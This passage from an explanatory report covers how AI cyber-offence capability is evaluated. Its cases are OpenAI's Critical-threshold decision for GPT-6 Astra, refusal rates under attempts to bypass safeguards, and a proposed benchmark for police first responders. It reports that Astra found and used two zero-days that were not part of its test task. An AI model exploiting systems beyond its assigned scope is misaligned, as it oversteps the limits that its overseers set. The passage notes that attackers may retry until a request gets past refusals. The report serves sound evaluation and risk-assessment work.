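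- Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Puzzle scores had been rising quickly before any model reached this level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But the threshold is about hardened real systems, so even a puzzle score of 100% would not show that a model had reached it.

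On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused work with GPT-6 Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

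OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra met the threshold. The evidence included both of Astra's ExploitBench results, the 100% score and the result on newer flaws. The test on newer flaws contained 20, so MindFort's figure of 20 probably refers to that test, not the one with the perfect score. During the test on newer flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the task.

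Experts also directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This result is much closer to the wording of the threshold than any benchmark score. It also shows that practitioners can add to benchmarks by choosing a realistic target and recognising a result that no answer key contains.

The decision still required judgement. The first condition refers to "many" systems, but the announcement describes expert-led tests on two. The condition also leaves "hardened" open to interpretation, which may be why Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model.

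The threshold describes what a model can do, so reaching it doesn't show how likely an attack is or how much damage to expect. As safeguards, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse harmful requests more often, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced security abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

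Murray and colleagues criticise this general approach because nobody measures how much the safeguards reduce the expected harm. The refusal rate alone doesn't measure this. 8.5% of requests get through, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one, but other safeguards might still stop the attack or lead OpenAI to close the account.

Even so, OpenAI was sensible to act when it could not rule out Critical capability. A false alarm would have delayed it by some weeks, while a missed danger could have harmed people who had no say in the decision. The safeguards do hinder defenders, and OpenAI expected them to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

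### Designing the test around the job

Practitioners can also contribute before testing begins. In 2024, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI published 14 recommendations for evaluating language models in cybersecurity. According to OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity*, the list starts with how people do the task. Evaluators should then define how they intend to use the model and be careful with existing datasets.

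Another recommendation is to state whether a test measures capability or risk, because judging risk also requires a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and how they could do it. According to SEI, Shing-hon Lau, one of its researchers, also called for tests of the whole system or of the person using the model. His advice came ten months before Lukošiūtė and Swanda's paper and makes much the same distinction.

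Nobody appears to have compared tests that follow all 14 recommendations with tests that don't. Later projects have tried parts of the approach, though they may not have taken it from this list. Practitioners sorted the knowledge points in CSEBenchmark, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI review the Zero Energy network, and Hahn and colleagues built and revised tools with SOC staff.

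Sleeba C and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, start with the police officer who arrives first after a cybercrime, a user whom most security benchmarks leave out. This officer may know little about computers, and the victim may be able to say only that some files have strange names. Within minutes, the officer has to decide whether to disconnect the machine, what to photograph and when to call a specialist. Switching off a computer can erase evidence held in its memory, including keys that might unlock the victim's files.

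The researchers asked the model DeepSeek in several ways whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware. In three of the five examples they published, it advised turning the computer off, and in the other two it advised leaving it on. A benchmark with only one version of the question could have recorded either a right or a wrong answer, depending on the wording.

Sleeba C and Nath give "do not shut down immediately" as the correct answer because it protects evidence, but they note that some official guidance recommends shutting down immediately to stop ransomware from spreading. A hospital that is losing patient records may reasonably have different priorities from a detective, so practitioners have to help decide which answers count as correct, as well as which questions to ask.

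The paper identifies four things that existing benchmarks largely miss: whether a non-specialist can follow the advice, how much damage a wrong answer would do, whether the advice follows police procedure, and whether a court would accept the resulting evidence. Accounting for damage could change which model ranks first. Suppose one assistant gives 95 good answers out of 100, but its five mistakes would all destroy evidence. Another gives 90 good answers and makes ten harmless mistakes. The first is more accurate, but if each good answer earns one point, a harmless mistake loses one and a destructive mistake loses ten, the first scores 45 and the second 80. Police and prosecutors would be better placed than benchmark designers to choose those penalties.

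So far, this benchmark is a proposal. Sleeba C and Nath based it on a survey of published work and some reports they could not disclose. Officers may describe a crime scene quite differently from the way researchers expect, so a sensible next step would be to have them try out draft questions.

### Cost, speed and remaining unknowns

| Approach | Has anyone tried it? | Cost and speed | What it leaves unknown |
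|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about adoption and impact, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda | Once, by the researchers themselves | Cheap once a capability test exists | How much weight each factor deserves |
| Expert workshop, by Murray and colleagues | Once, for one step of an attack | Two hours, and $200 for each expert who could accept it | Which group of experts was right |
| Full risk models, by Murray and colleagues | Nine scenarios, one with a human panel | Weeks or months with people | How defenders will respond, and how accurate the totals are |
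| Simulated panel, by *Scalable Delphi* | On three benchmarks and three earlier expert studies | Cheap and quick to repeat | Whether the estimates of harm are right |
| Capability threshold, by OpenAI | Yes, for GPT-6 Astra | Days for the first warning, about three and a half weeks more for the decision | How likely harm is, and how much the safeguards reduce it |
| Test for police first responders, by Sleeba C and Nath | No | Unknown, but it would need time from police and legal experts | Whether a high score leads to better investigations |

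The cheapest approaches are also the easiest to repeat, which matters because a new model can make a study outdated within months. A research team could use simulated experts to find out which assumptions change the total most, then pay human experts to examine only those. A trial would be better still for assumptions about what people can do with a model. For example, Yu and colleagues' comparison of testers with and without a model could replace a guess about one step of an attack, at least for attackers with similar skills and a similar target.

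Trials can't supply every number in a risk model. Researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers for an experiment on espionage, and they can't test a language model that doesn't exist yet. They will still need expert judgement in those cases. If they publish each expert's estimate and reasons, as the malware workshop did, readers can at least see when an average combines two incompatible views.
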